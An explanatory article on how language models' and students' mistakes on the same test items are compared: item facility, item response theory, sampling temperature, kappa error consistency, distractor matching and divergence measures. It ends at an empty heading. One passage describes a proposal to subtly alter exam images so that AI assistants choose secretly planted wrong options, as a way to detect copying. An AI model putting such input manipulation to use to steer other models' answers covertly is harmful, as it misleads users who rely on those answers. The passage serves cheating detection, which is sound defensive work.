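# Mistakes of language models and human students on the same test questions, and the difficulty of comparing them fairly

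## What is compared when students and language models take the same test

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a given text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Researchers and journalists often give these programs tests meant for students, such as university entrance exams, school science papers and diagnostic quizzes in physics. Most reports of the results compare only the share of questions that the model and the students got right. A smaller body of research looks at the wrong answers. Two test-takers with equal scores may have missed different questions or given different wrong answers to the same question.

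In an invented example, a multiple-choice question asks for the acceleration of a ball thrown straight up, at the highest point of its flight, ignoring air resistance. The correct answer is B, because gravity pulls on the ball just as hard at the top as anywhere else, even though the ball's speed there is zero. One hundred students answer once each, and one model answers 100 times, starting afresh each time.

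| Option | Students choosing it (of 100) | Model runs choosing it (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Zero | 45 | 0 |
| B. 9.8 m/s² downward (correct) | 40 | 80 |
| C. 9.8 m/s² upward | 6 | 0 |
| D. It depends on the ball's mass | 9 | 20 |

Students and a language model that take the same test can be compared by their scores, by which questions they miss, and by which wrong options they choose. Suppose 100 students answer a question about a ball and a model answers it 100 times, and 40 of the students and 80 of the model's runs are correct. On a second question, which relies on a drawing, 80 students and 40 runs are correct. Both sides average 60% over the two questions, so their scores are tied, but most of the students miss the ball question and most of the model's runs miss the drawing question. Three quarters of the students who miss the ball question choose "zero", an answer the model never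 gives.

Test designers call each question an item and whoever answers it, a person or a model, a respondent. An item consists of a stem (the question itself), a key (the right option) and distractors (the wrong ones), which have to be plausible. In the sample item in *ItemSight*, an article about software for analysing tests, a young man has sudden chest pain. The key is a collapsed lung, and the distractors are a blood clot in the lung, a heart attack and asthma, all of which a medical student with a weak grasp of the material might suspect.

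Item facility is the share of a group that answers an item correctly, so for these students the ball item has a facility of 0.40. Many textbooks call the same number the difficulty index, which is confusing because a high value means an easy item. *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index* gives 30% to 70% as the recommended range and counts anything above 70% as easy. Item discrimination is the correlation between respondents' results on one item and on the whole test. The ball item discriminates well if the 40 students who chose B also did well on the rest of the test, and hardly at all if they were a random 40.

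A misconception is a stable wrong idea that leads a student to predictable wrong answers, such as the belief that an object with no speed has no acceleration. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test whose wrong options are written to match such misconceptions, usually after interviews with students. The best-known, the Force Concept Inventory, dates from 1992 and covers Newtonian mechanics. David Hestenes, one of its creators, reported in 1998 that nearly 80% of students in introductory college physics could state Newton's third law at the start of the course, but fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end.

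A respondent's error profile is the pattern of which items it gets wrong and which distractors it chooses. Students and language models can have sharply different profiles. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) compares them on a 21-item inventory on relative motion that had never appeared online, so its items could not have been in any model's training data. At the University of Trento, 267 first-year students answered it. Around the turn of 2026, the researchers gave each item 30 times to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and to two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.2 averaged 73%, compared with 62% for the students. But on an item about a drone crossing a river, seen from a passing boat, about 84% of the students were right, while GPT-5.2 chose the same distractor all 30 times.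 It had misread the drawing and then applied correct physics to its misreading. Turning the reasoning mode on raised its average to about 85%, but its score on the drone item stayed near zero.

### How students go wrong

The 60 students who missed the ball item did so for different reasons. Some hold the misconception, and some never learned the topic and guessed. Others know the physics but slipped, perhaps by reading "acceleration" as "speed" or ticking the wrong box, and a few may have been tired by the time they reached the item. A single answer sheet does not show which reason applies to a given student.

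The answers of 100 students to a multiple-choice question can roughly show how many knew the answer, how many held a misconception and how many guessed, because misconceptions concentrate answers on one wrong option while blind guesses scatter. Suppose a question has four options, one of them the common wrong answer "zero", and the 15 students who chose C or D were all guessing blindly. Then about 30 students guessed in all, of whom seven or eight chose the right answer and as many chose "zero". That leaves about 32 students who knew the answer and about 38 who believed the wrong one. This estimate assumes blind guessing, but students seldom guess blindly. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiveK12Bench* that exam items often let a student find the correct answer by elimination, without working through the underlying concepts.

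Item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict a respondent's chance of success on an item, has a term for this kind of luck. The version that Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, use is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b the item's difficulty, a its discrimination and c the guessing parameter, the chance of success for someone far too weak for the item. Take a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2. An average student (θ = 0) then has a 50% chance, a strong one (θ = 2) about 85%, and a very weak one (θ = −3) still 22%.

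A wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the question was hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a reliability test for models, includes only questions that at least three of four people had solved. It reports that a reviewer checked the 248 wrong human answers collected while the test was being made and attributed 244 of them to the person's own mistake, not to a fault in the question or its answer key.

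### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values raise the chance of picking unlikely ones.

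A model's test score can change with the temperature setting even though the model itself stays the same. Suppose the model in the example must reply with a single letter, and at a temperature of 1 it gives B a probability of 0.8 and D a probability of 0.2. Its runs then come out about as in the table, with about 80 in 100 correct. Halving the temperature raises the odds of B over D from 4:1 to 16:1, so about 94 runs in 100 are correct. At a temperature of zero, all of them are.

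Most current models also write out reasoning before they answer, so one randomly chosen word early in the text can change the final answer. Tufino's team saw this on an item about a pendulum with a rigid rod in free fall. GPT-5.2 gave the correct answer, circular motion, in 60% of runs. In the rest, it wrote that the circular motion could not continue, concluded that the path was a straight line, found no such option and chose a parabola as the closest. With the reasoning mode on, it was right every time.

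How much answers vary between runs depends heavily on the model. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same general-knowledge items ten times and counted an item as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers matched. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was consistent on 53% of items at a temperature of 0.3 and on 11% at 1.0. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% and 94%, but at the lower temperature it gave a consistent wrong answer on 18% of items. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran small models twice this way on rephrased school maths problems, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed. The paper attributes these changes to the software that runs the models.

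Researchers can also read the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A to D instead of sampling an answer. Säuberli and colleagues did this for 18 models. Because the order of the options affects the result, they presented each item four times, with every option appearing once in each position, and averaged the probabilities. They tried interpreting these averages in two ways, as the distribution of answers across a group of test-takers and as the probability that one average test-taker answers correctly.

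The students' 40 out of 100 reflects differences between people who each answered once, while the model's 80 out of 100 reflects how much one respondent's answers vary. Large models' answers vary very little. The larger models in that study put nearly all their probability on a single option, whereas real groups of students rarely agree that closely. To get answers resembling a class's, Säuberli and colleagues had to raise the temperature until the spread fitted the students' as closely as possible.

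### The same answer for different reasons

In the example, nine students and 20 model runs chose "it depends on the ball's mass". The students may think that heavy things fall faster, but the table doesn't show why the model chose that answer. A model can also misread part of a question and still answer correctly. On one of the Trento items, about a fluid on a slope, Gemini 3 Flash described the drawing wrongly in 23 of 30 runs but chose the correct answer in all 30, because its misreading affected only one of the wrong options.

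Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving human tests to AI with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test designers calibrate human tests on a defined human population, and outside that population the score may not measure the same thing. This argument is strongest against inferring human traits such as intelligence from a total score. It is weaker against recording which questions students and models get wrong and which wrong options they choose, as long as nobody treats matching errors as proof of a common cause.

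Some researchers argue that people's and models' mistakes have common causes, and they have stronger evidence than similar total scores. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem made both people and models more or less accurate, often in the same direction. But models learn from human writing, so they could make errors that look like people's without sharing the causes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (November 2026) has a mixed result that fits either view. It sorted wrong solutions to grid puzzles into types and found that models and people made similar types of error, but the order of presentation had a weaker and less consistent effect on the models.

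### Why anyone makes the comparison

One reason to compare models with students is to reduce the cost of testing exams. Before an important exam is used, its designers try the items on hundreds or thousands of people to find faulty ones and measure each item's facility (the share of people who answer it correctly) and discrimination (how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers). A model could replace some of those people if it missed the same items as students and chose the same wrong answers, so a model that gets everything right is useless for this purpose.

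Wrong answers can also help teachers detect students who use AI in exams. A perfect paper doesn't prove AI use, because a well-prepared student can get everything right too. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) therefore proposes planting errors. For each item, the teacher secretly picks one wrong option and subtly alters the accompanying image so that an AI assistant is more likely to choose it. A student whose answers match many of the secret options has probably copied. The scheme targets students who copy wholesale and will miss those who check the assistant's answers or use it for only a few items. Statisticians were already publishing methods for spotting copied multiple-choice answers in the 1990s, and *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) discusses that literature after a widely publicised classroom case.

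The remaining reason to compare mistakes is that a tutor or grader whose mistakes differ from the students' may mislead them in ways that nobody expects. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a model giving feedback on a mock statistics exam got the scale of a regression variable wrong in 30 pieces of feedback.

### Few mistakes left to compare

Strong models now answer most items on many student tests correctly. In January 2026 the Tokyo company LifePrompt gave ChatGPT Japan's unified university entrance exam, and it scored 97% across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine (Bernama, *ChatGPT Gets Full Marks In 9 Japan Unified University Entrance Exam Subjects*, 2026). The company also found that ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking beat the best human candidates in the entrance exams of Tokyo and Kyoto universities, though ChatGPT had failed Tokyo's in 2024 (Kyodo News, *In Japan, ChatGPT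 tops 2 universities' entrance exams*). In November 2026 Jung gave several AI tools 74 English reading and maths items from South Korea's entrance exam (*It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 right. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right and one wrong, and left two blank where it could not read a graph. On the 46 maths items, the free version of ChatGPT got 32 right and two wrong, and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. A student would normally guess on such items, so even counting the mistakes requires deciding how to treat unanswered items.

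Gemini 3 Flash answered 17 of the 21 Trento items correctly in every run, which leaves only four items for comparing its mistakes with the students'. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with downloadable weights on 1,078 middle-school and 1,150 high-school science items that an AI had written. Several of the smaller models, which a school could run on its own computers, also reached high accuracy, and a model's size did not consistently predict how well it did. No students took these items, so the models' mistakes on them cannot be compared with students' mistakes.

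Some errors reappear when marking is stricter. Wang and colleagues built their benchmark from 200 Chinese high-school exam papers published in 2026. The score of GPT-5, now an older model, fell from 79 points to 53 when they also marked its working and efficiency. Part of that drop comes from the scoring rule, which favours short answers in a way that few school examiners would, so the drop is a poor measure of how many more errors the stricter marking found.

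The remaining errors need checking before anyone interprets them. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined cases counted as errors on six physics benchmarks and found that the benchmark was at fault in 63% of the cases they audited.

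## How agreement between two sets of mistakes is measured

Once the answer key is sound, a researcher still has to measure how alike the two sets of mistakes are. Four measures are common. Error consistency and the correlation of item facilities concern which items the respondents miss. The distractor match rate and the distance between answer distributions concern which wrong options they choose. All four are simple to compute but easy to misread, often because the model scores far above the students.

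### Correlating item facilities

The simplest approach is to check whether the items that are hard for students are also hard for the model. For each item, p is the students' facility and m is the model's chance of a correct answer, either the share of its runs that are correct or the probability it assigns to the right option. Pearson's correlation across the items is

r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

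where p̄ and m̄ are the averages over all items. It is 1 if m rises with p along a straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if m falls as p rises along a straight line. Säuberli and colleagues could use it because the American school tests and Cambridge English exams they worked with come with each item's facility, though not with individual students' answers.

Suppose 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30% of students answer five test items correctly, and a model answers the same items correctly in 100%, 100%, 90%, 80% and 80% of its runs. The correlation is 0.98, although the model averages 90% and the students 60%. A high correlation therefore means only that the items fall in a similar order of difficulty for the model and the students.

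The measure is unreliable or undefined for strong models. If the model gets all five items right every time, m does not vary and the formula divides by zero. If it always misses one item and always gets the other four right, the correlation depends entirely on which item it misses. The correlation is 0.66 if that item has a facility of 0.3, and −0.66 if it has a facility of 0.9. For Gemini 3 Flash on the Trento inventory, the four items it missed at least once would largely determine the result.

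### Error consistency

Geirhos and two co-authors wanted to know whether people and image-recognition models misjudge the same pictures. For this purpose Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen had published in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters. They called the result error consistency:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

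Observed agreement is the share of items that both respondents get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share on which they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For respondents with scores p₁ and p₂ it is

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa is 1 if both miss exactly the same items, 0 if their mistakes overlap as much as chance would produce, and negative if they overlap less.

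Correcting for chance agreement matters most when scores are high. Two respondents who each score 95% on a 100-item test agree on 90 items even if they never miss the same one, as Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. If they share one of their five misses, kappa rises to 0.16, and each further shared miss adds 0.21. One ambiguous item that both miss can therefore make unrelated sets of mistakes look somewhat similar.

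*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa using a model of two respondents with equal scores, in which one copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and answers the rest independently. Kappa then equals the share copied, so a kappa of 0.3 is what copying on three items in ten would produce.

Kappa normally requires individual answers, which test publishers seldom release, but facilities can stand in for them. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, a study of how people and models group shapes and colours, compared each model with the share of people who were right on each item. The result differed by at most 0.013 from the average kappa over the individual people. They also rewrote the formula as

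kappa = 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected agreement)

where Cov(m, p) is the covariance between the model's results and the facilities. Pearson's correlation has the same covariance on top and divides it by the two standard deviations instead. The two measures always have the same sign but can differ a lot in size. In the five-item example, a model that misses only the hardest item has a correlation of 0.66 and a kappa of 0.27.

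### How unequal scores cap kappa

Suppose a student gets 60 of 100 items right and a model gets 95 right. Expected agreement is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59. Agreement is highest if the model's five misses all fall on items that the student also missed. Both are then right on 60 items and wrong on five, which makes 65%. It is lowest if the five misses all fall on items that the student got right, which leaves 55 items that both got right and none that both got wrong. Kappa must therefore lie between

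(0.55 − 0.59) / 0.41 = −0.10 and (0.65 − 0.59) / 0.41 = 0.15

Here the student also missed four of the five items that the model missed, yet kappa is 0.10, which looks negligible on a scale that runs to 1. A low kappa between a strong model and an average student may reflect only the gap between their scores.

The copying example leads to the same limit. A model that copied the student's result on one item in eight and got everything else right would score 95%, so a model with that score can't have copied more than one item in eight.

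If the model is perfect, kappa is 0 if the student makes any mistakes and undefined if the student is also perfect. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing material on which people are right about half the time, because kappa then equals the share of copied results even when the model's score differs from theirs. This makes kappa easier to interpret but doesn't remove the cap. Kappa between a 95% model and a 50% student still cannot exceed 0.10, because the model cannot have copied more than a tenth of the student's results. For practical experiments, they suggest accuracies of around 75% and never above 90%.

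They also discuss an earlier proposal to rescale kappa between its lowest and highest possible values. For the student and model above, the whole scale would then span five misses, so a single item could move the result by a fifth of the scale.

Short tests also make kappa estimates imprecise. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of respondents and found that even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval around kappa was about 0.2 wide. They advise at least 1,000 answers per respondent, but few students would sit through an exam that long, and the Trento inventory has 21 items.

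### Comparing a model with students of equal ability

Item response theory lets a researcher compare a model that scores 95% with a hypothetical student of equal ability, rather than with a student who scores 60%. The three-parameter formula introduced earlier gives the hypothetical student's chance of answering each item correctly, based on the student's ability θ and the item's difficulty b, discrimination a and guessing parameter c.

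Ability (θ) and difficulty (b) are on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1, which is 60% if c is 0.2. Discrimination (a) sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, students of ability 0 and 1 have chances of 50% and 70% if a = 1, but 35% and 85% if a = 3. Blind guessing among four options would make c 0.25, but a tempting wrong option can lower it.

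Estimating these parameters requires more students than computing item facilities (the proportion of students who answer each item correctly) does. But the parameters do not depend on which students took the item, so researchers can compare respondents who answered different items.

Suppose a model has an ability of 2, and two items with a = 1 and c = 0.2 have difficulties of −1 and 2. The formula gives the model a 96% chance of answering the easy item correctly and a 60% chance on the hard one. A student of the same ability is about 17 times as likely to miss only the hard item as to miss only the easy one. If the model misses only the easy item in many such pairs, its error profile differs from that of such students, even though its total score is the same.

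Säuberli and colleagues set θ to 0 in the formula to compute the chance that an average student would get each item right, then correlated these chances with the model's probabilities. They did the same with the proportion of real students who got each item right and found correlations close to 1, so the formula does not explain a low correlation for a model.

The formula covers only whether an answer is right or wrong, not which distractor a respondent chose. It also assumes that a single ability score accounts for a respondent's success on every item of a scale. No single score would predict, for example, that GPT-5.2 would outscore the Trento students overall and still fail the drone item every time. If a model is stronger than every student in the sample, the sample has no students of equal ability to compare it with, and the model's predicted results are an extrapolation.

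### Comparing the wrong answers

In the ball example, a student may answer that the acceleration at the top is zero while the model answers that it depends on the ball's mass. Kappa counts this item as agreement because both are wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with students taking a quiz. If two students keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be ambiguous. An analysis that records only that both were wrong cannot reveal either possibility.

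One way to measure agreement is to take only the items that both respondents missed, count how often their wrong answers are identical, and correct for chance with the kappa formula. The chance rate is calculated from how often each respondent gives each label. This works for classifying pictures, where "cat" means the same thing every time. In a multiple-choice exam, option B on one item is unrelated to option B on the next, so the chance rate has to be calculated separately for each item.

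Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compare a model with a whole group of students. For the items the model gets wrong, they count how often its answer is the students' most common wrong answer. With three wrong options per item, a model that picked among them at random would match the students a third of the time.

A match rate gives no credit for choosing a distractor that is almost as popular as the favourite. Liu and colleagues therefore also compute what they call an alignment score for each item the model misses, and average it over those items:

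alignment score = (share of students who chose the model's wrong option) / (share who chose the most popular wrong option)

In their example, students choose the three distractors at rates of 30%, 20% and 15%. A model that picks the second of these scores 20/30, or 0.67, which Liu and colleagues interpret as partial agreement with the students. But a model that picks a distractor at random averages

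(30/30 + 20/30 + 15/30) / 3 = 0.72

so the model in the example did slightly worse than an average random pick. The floor also varies from item to item. It is 1 if all three distractors are equally popular, because any wrong answer then gets full marks, and it approaches one third if nearly all the students who go wrong choose the same option. On the ball item, where the distractors drew 45%, 9% and 6% of the students, it is 0.44. An average alignment score is hard to interpret without the floor for the same items, and Liu and colleagues report averages between 0.65 and 0.80 without one.

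Both figures also cover a different set of items for each model. Of the 3,202 items in the study, the smallest model missed 1,781 and the largest missed 435. Items that only weak models miss may have different distractors from items that strong models miss, so a difference between two models' match rates may come from the items.

Liu and colleagues also correlate the model's probabilities for the distractors with the students' choices. They sensibly leave out the correct answer, because a model could otherwise score well just by knowing it. With three distractors and no ties, the rank correlation for a single item can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so it takes many items to learn anything from it.

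### Distance between answer distributions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the full spread of answers on an item, including the correct one. If s is the share of students who choose an option and m is the model's probability for it, then

KL = Σ s × ln(s / m)

with the sum running over all options. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Säuberli and colleagues averaged it over all items in a test and compared each model with two artificial respondents. One gives every option a probability of 25%. The other always gives the correct option the same, higher probability and splits the rest evenly among the distractors, so it knows the answers but not which mistakes are tempting. On the ball item the first has a divergence of 0.28 from the students. The second, if it gives the correct option 40%, has a divergence of 0.22. A model has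 to come closer than the second one to show any knowledge of what tempts students, and few of those tested managed it.

The ball item also shows how the measure fails. The model never answered "zero" in 100 runs, while 45% of the students did, so m = 0 and the divergence is infinite. If the model's real probability is instead 1% for "zero", 1% for the upward option and 79% for the correct answer, the divergence is 1.48. If the two rare options have a probability of 0.1% each and the correct answer 79.9%, it is 2.65. A hundred runs cannot distinguish these two cases, and in both the model scores far worse than a respondent that gives every option 25%.

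KL divergence heavily penalises a confident model that gives little probability to an option many students choose. Raising the temperature reduces this penalty. Säuberli and colleagues chose the best temperature for each subject and grade on the same items they used to evaluate the models, so their divergences are lower than a researcher without student answers to tune on would get.

The result also depends on which distribution comes first. For the ball item, swapping s and m in the formula changes the value from infinity to 0.71. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions, measures how far each is from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. It gives the same value in either order and stays finite when one distribution contains zeros. For the ball item it is 0.22, and its maximum possible value is 0.69.

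### How much students agree with one another

Students also differ from each other in their mistakes, so a model's agreement with students should be compared with the agreement between students, measured in the same way on the same items. If two students from the same class typically have a kappa of 0.3, a model that has a kappa of 0.3 with them agrees with them as much as another student does. The best-documented examples come from vision research, where error consistency was developed.

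In one of the 2020 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, ten people sorted 1,280 pictures into 16 categories after seeing each for a fifth of a second. Each picture showed an object with the surface texture of a different object. The average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model. It was 0.066 between people and a model designed to imitate the brain's visual system. The two models had a kappa of 0.711 with each other. The models' agreement with people was about a fifth of the agreement between people, which was itself far below the maximum of 1.

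This comparison is possible only if several people answer the same items. In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues had to collect new answers for twelve sets of pictures because the earlier experiment had shown different pictures to different people. Across all 17 sets, people agreed more with one another than with the models. Klein and colleagues later added confidence intervals to these results. The gap between people and models remained, but the intervals of neighbouring models overlapped, so the ranking of the models was much less certain.

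In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people on distorted pictures. Each person saw different pictures, so each picture had only one human answer and no two people could be compared. The kappas between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Because these were well below 1, they concluded that people and models still behave quite differently. But two people might not reach a kappa above 0.45 with each other on such pictures either.

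The human figure is an average, so a model can exceed it. Athreya and Malladi used 80 black silhouettes that ten people had tried to recognise. The average kappa over the 45 pairs of people was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Four commercial models matched or exceeded the average, with the highest values between 0.54 and 0.59. The most typical of the ten people reached 0.616 with the rest of the group. The human average is better described as the agreement between a typical pair of people than as a ceiling, the term researchers often use. With only ten people, the average is also uncertain.

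Agreement between people also changes with difficulty. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted pictures by how far people's accuracy fell below their accuracy on clear ones. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another at the same kind and level of distortion. Models ranked differently on moderately and severely distorted pictures. On the hardest pictures, where people were only guessing, their agreement collapsed, and the researchers excluded these pictures from the comparison. By the same logic, an exam question on which nearly all students guess cannot show whether a model fails like a student.

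Unequal scores can also make agreement between people a misleading baseline. Klein and colleagues point out that people's scores are usually closer to one another than to the models', so kappa between people tends to be higher for that reason alone. Two students who both score 60% can reach a kappa of 1, while the 95% model from the earlier example cannot exceed 0.15 with either of them. A fairer baseline for that model is the kappa between students who score 60% and students who score 95%, because the same maximum applies to both comparisons.

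The shares of students who chose each option are enough to compute a baseline for agreement on distractors. If the distractors drew 30%, 20% and 15% of the students, the most common one accounts for 30 of every 65 wrong answers, or 46%. The table compares a random pick among the distractors with the answer of a randomly chosen student who answered incorrectly.

| Students choosing each distractor | Match rate, random pick | Match rate, student | Alignment score, random pick | Alignment score, student |
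|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 20%, 15% | 33% | 46% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 45%, 9%, 6% (ball item) | 33% | 75% | 0.44 | 0.79 |

On the item in the first row, real students score only 0.06 higher on alignment than a random pick, so it would take a great many such items to distinguish a model that errs like a student from one that picks its wrong answers at random. The difference is 0.35 on the ball item, where the most popular wrong answer matches a common misconception.

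## Whether models fail the questions that students find hard

A model can struggle with the same questions as students even if it chooses different wrong options. But in most studies so far, the share of students who answer a question correctly is only loosely related to a model's chance of answering it correctly, and the strongest models miss too few questions for the comparison to work.

### School and language tests with 18 open models

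Säuberli and colleagues tested 18 models that anyone can download, from the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen families. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They date from about 2024 and are well behind current models. The researchers used 549 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme for grades 4, 8 and 12, with 252 on reading, 204 on US history and 93 on economics. They took another 504 from Cambridge reading exams for learners of English, at four levels from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced).

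The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. Averaging over the four orderings of the options kept items whose correct answer was printed first from looking artificially easy for a model that tends to choose A.

Raising the temperature enlarges the small differences between items in a very confident model's probabilities. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 99% on one item and 99.9% on another, and one other option has the rest, a temperature of 3 changes these to 82% and 91%. The researchers tuned the temperature on the same items they used to judge the models, so they treat their results as an upper bound. This is only roughly true for the correlations, because they chose the temperature that best matched the spread of students' answers, not the one that gave the highest correlation.

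The agreement between models and students was modest, and it was strongest on the B1 Cambridge items. There, the correlation between a model's probability of being right and the item's facility (how easy students found it) ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, depending on the model, which means the two shared about 10% to 31% of their variation. On the American items, most of the statistically significant correlations were in reading and 8th-grade history, and they varied widely between grades.

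On some 4th-grade history items, the correlations between the models and an average student, as estimated by item response theory, were significantly negative, meaning the models tended to be more confident in the right answer on items that the student was more likely to miss. This could be because some facts that few fourth-graders know are common in the text the models learn from, but nobody tested that explanation. The negative results come from small groups of items, and with so many correlations computed, about one in twenty would look significant by chance.

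Two things could explain why reading came out better than history and economics. Models may resemble people more when a passage supplies the answer, as in reading items, than when they have to rely on memory, as in history items. But the history and economics items used pictures more often, and the models saw only a written description of each picture. The study cannot separate these explanations.

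The models agreed with one another about which questions were hard far more than any of them agreed with the students, and models of similar size agreed especially closely. What makes a question hard for a model therefore seems to be largely the same across companies and model families. If a panel of different models replaced a trial group of students, adding more models might only repeat the same pattern.

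### The claim that better models agree less

The correlations in that study showed no clear trend with model size. A smaller study did find a difference between weaker and stronger models. In *The answer may vary*, Buhl (2025) gave 60 multiple-choice items on anaesthesiology to clinical fellows, who are doctors training in a specialism, and ran five models from 2024 on the same items 100 times each. The models were ChatGPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Llama 3.2. The fellows averaged 57% and the models between 58% and 85%. For three models, the share of correct runs on each item had a correlation of 0.28 or 0.29 with the share of fellows who were right. The two highest-scoring models showed no correlation. Buhl suggests that models may get worse at predicting human performance as they become more powerful.

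That conclusion does not follow directly from these figures, because a high score limits the correlation by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 answered consistently from run to run. For a model that always gives the same answer to an item, there are only rights and wrongs to correlate, and the best it can do is to miss exactly the items that people found hardest. Buhl used Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranking of the items instead of the raw percentages. If the model scores p and no two items are equally hard for people, the highest value it can reach is

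√(3p(1 − p))

| Model's score | Highest possible correlation | One third of the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 85% | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 0.17 | 0.06 |

A model that scores 58% and has a correlation of 0.28 has reached a third of its maximum correlation. For a model that scores 85%, a third of the maximum is only 0.21. With 60 items, a correlation has to be about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the second model's results could easily appear unrelated to the fellows' results. Models whose answers vary between runs are less constrained, since their share of correct runs can take any value between 0 and 1, but the range of these shares also shrinks as their scores approach 100%.

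The correlations are also uncertain because there are only sixty items. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.28 runs from about 0.03 to 0.50, so the three weaker models might agree with the fellows quite well or hardly at all. The difference between the weaker models and the two best could be noise, a ceiling effect or a real divergence, and the sample is too small to distinguish these explanations.

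None of the five models predicted item discrimination. Measuring discrimination requires a group with both strong and weak respondents, but 100 runs of one model all have the same ability. In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025), generative AI averaged 71.1 out of 100 across a first-year university maths curriculum and 128 students averaged 69.1, a difference that was not significant. However, the standard deviation of the overall marks was 15.1 for the students and only about 1.5 for the AI. A student who does badly on one question tends to do badly on others, whereas the AI's answers were independent of one another. Success on one item in a run therefore doesn't help predict how that run did on other items, even when the model's average is close to the students'.

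### Testing for a ceiling effect

If the ceiling effect alone explained the low agreement between models and students, agreement should rise when researchers use a finer measure than right or wrong. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 13 open models answer 667 items from the American licensing exam for doctors (USMLE) and 528 from the one for physician assistants (PANCE). They recorded whether each model answered correctly and how much probability it gave the correct option, so the two measures can be compared.

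When answers were scored only as right or wrong, the best model on each exam had a correlation of 0.27 with the items' difficulty for people. Using the models' probabilities instead raised the best correlation to 0.33 on the doctors' exam and 0.39 on the physician assistants' exam. So some of the apparent disagreement comes from ignoring near misses. But the gain is small, and the new correlations are still in the range that Säuberli's team found. They are also slightly inflated, because each is the best of 13 results.

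The models with the most informative answers were not the largest. On the doctors' exam, Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, gave the best probabilities, ahead of two models with about 120 billion. On the other exam the best was Llama 3.1 70B. The best right-or-wrong result there came from Granite 3.3 8B, one of the smallest models tested. Size is an imperfect guide to ability, particularly across model generations, but nothing here suggests a steady decline in agreement as models grow. It was weak for small models and weak for large ones. (Asking a model how hard an item would be for people, which Xiong and colleagues also tried, is a different task from having it answer the item.)

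High scores also cause a problem when researchers use a panel of simulated students to estimate how hard test items are. If nearly all of the simulated students get the easy items right, the panel cannot rank those items against each other. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), difficulty estimates become unreliable when the simulated students are too similar in ability, especially for easy items. The estimates also bunch together, so they cover a narrower range of difficulty than students actually experience.

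### Japanese quiz questions

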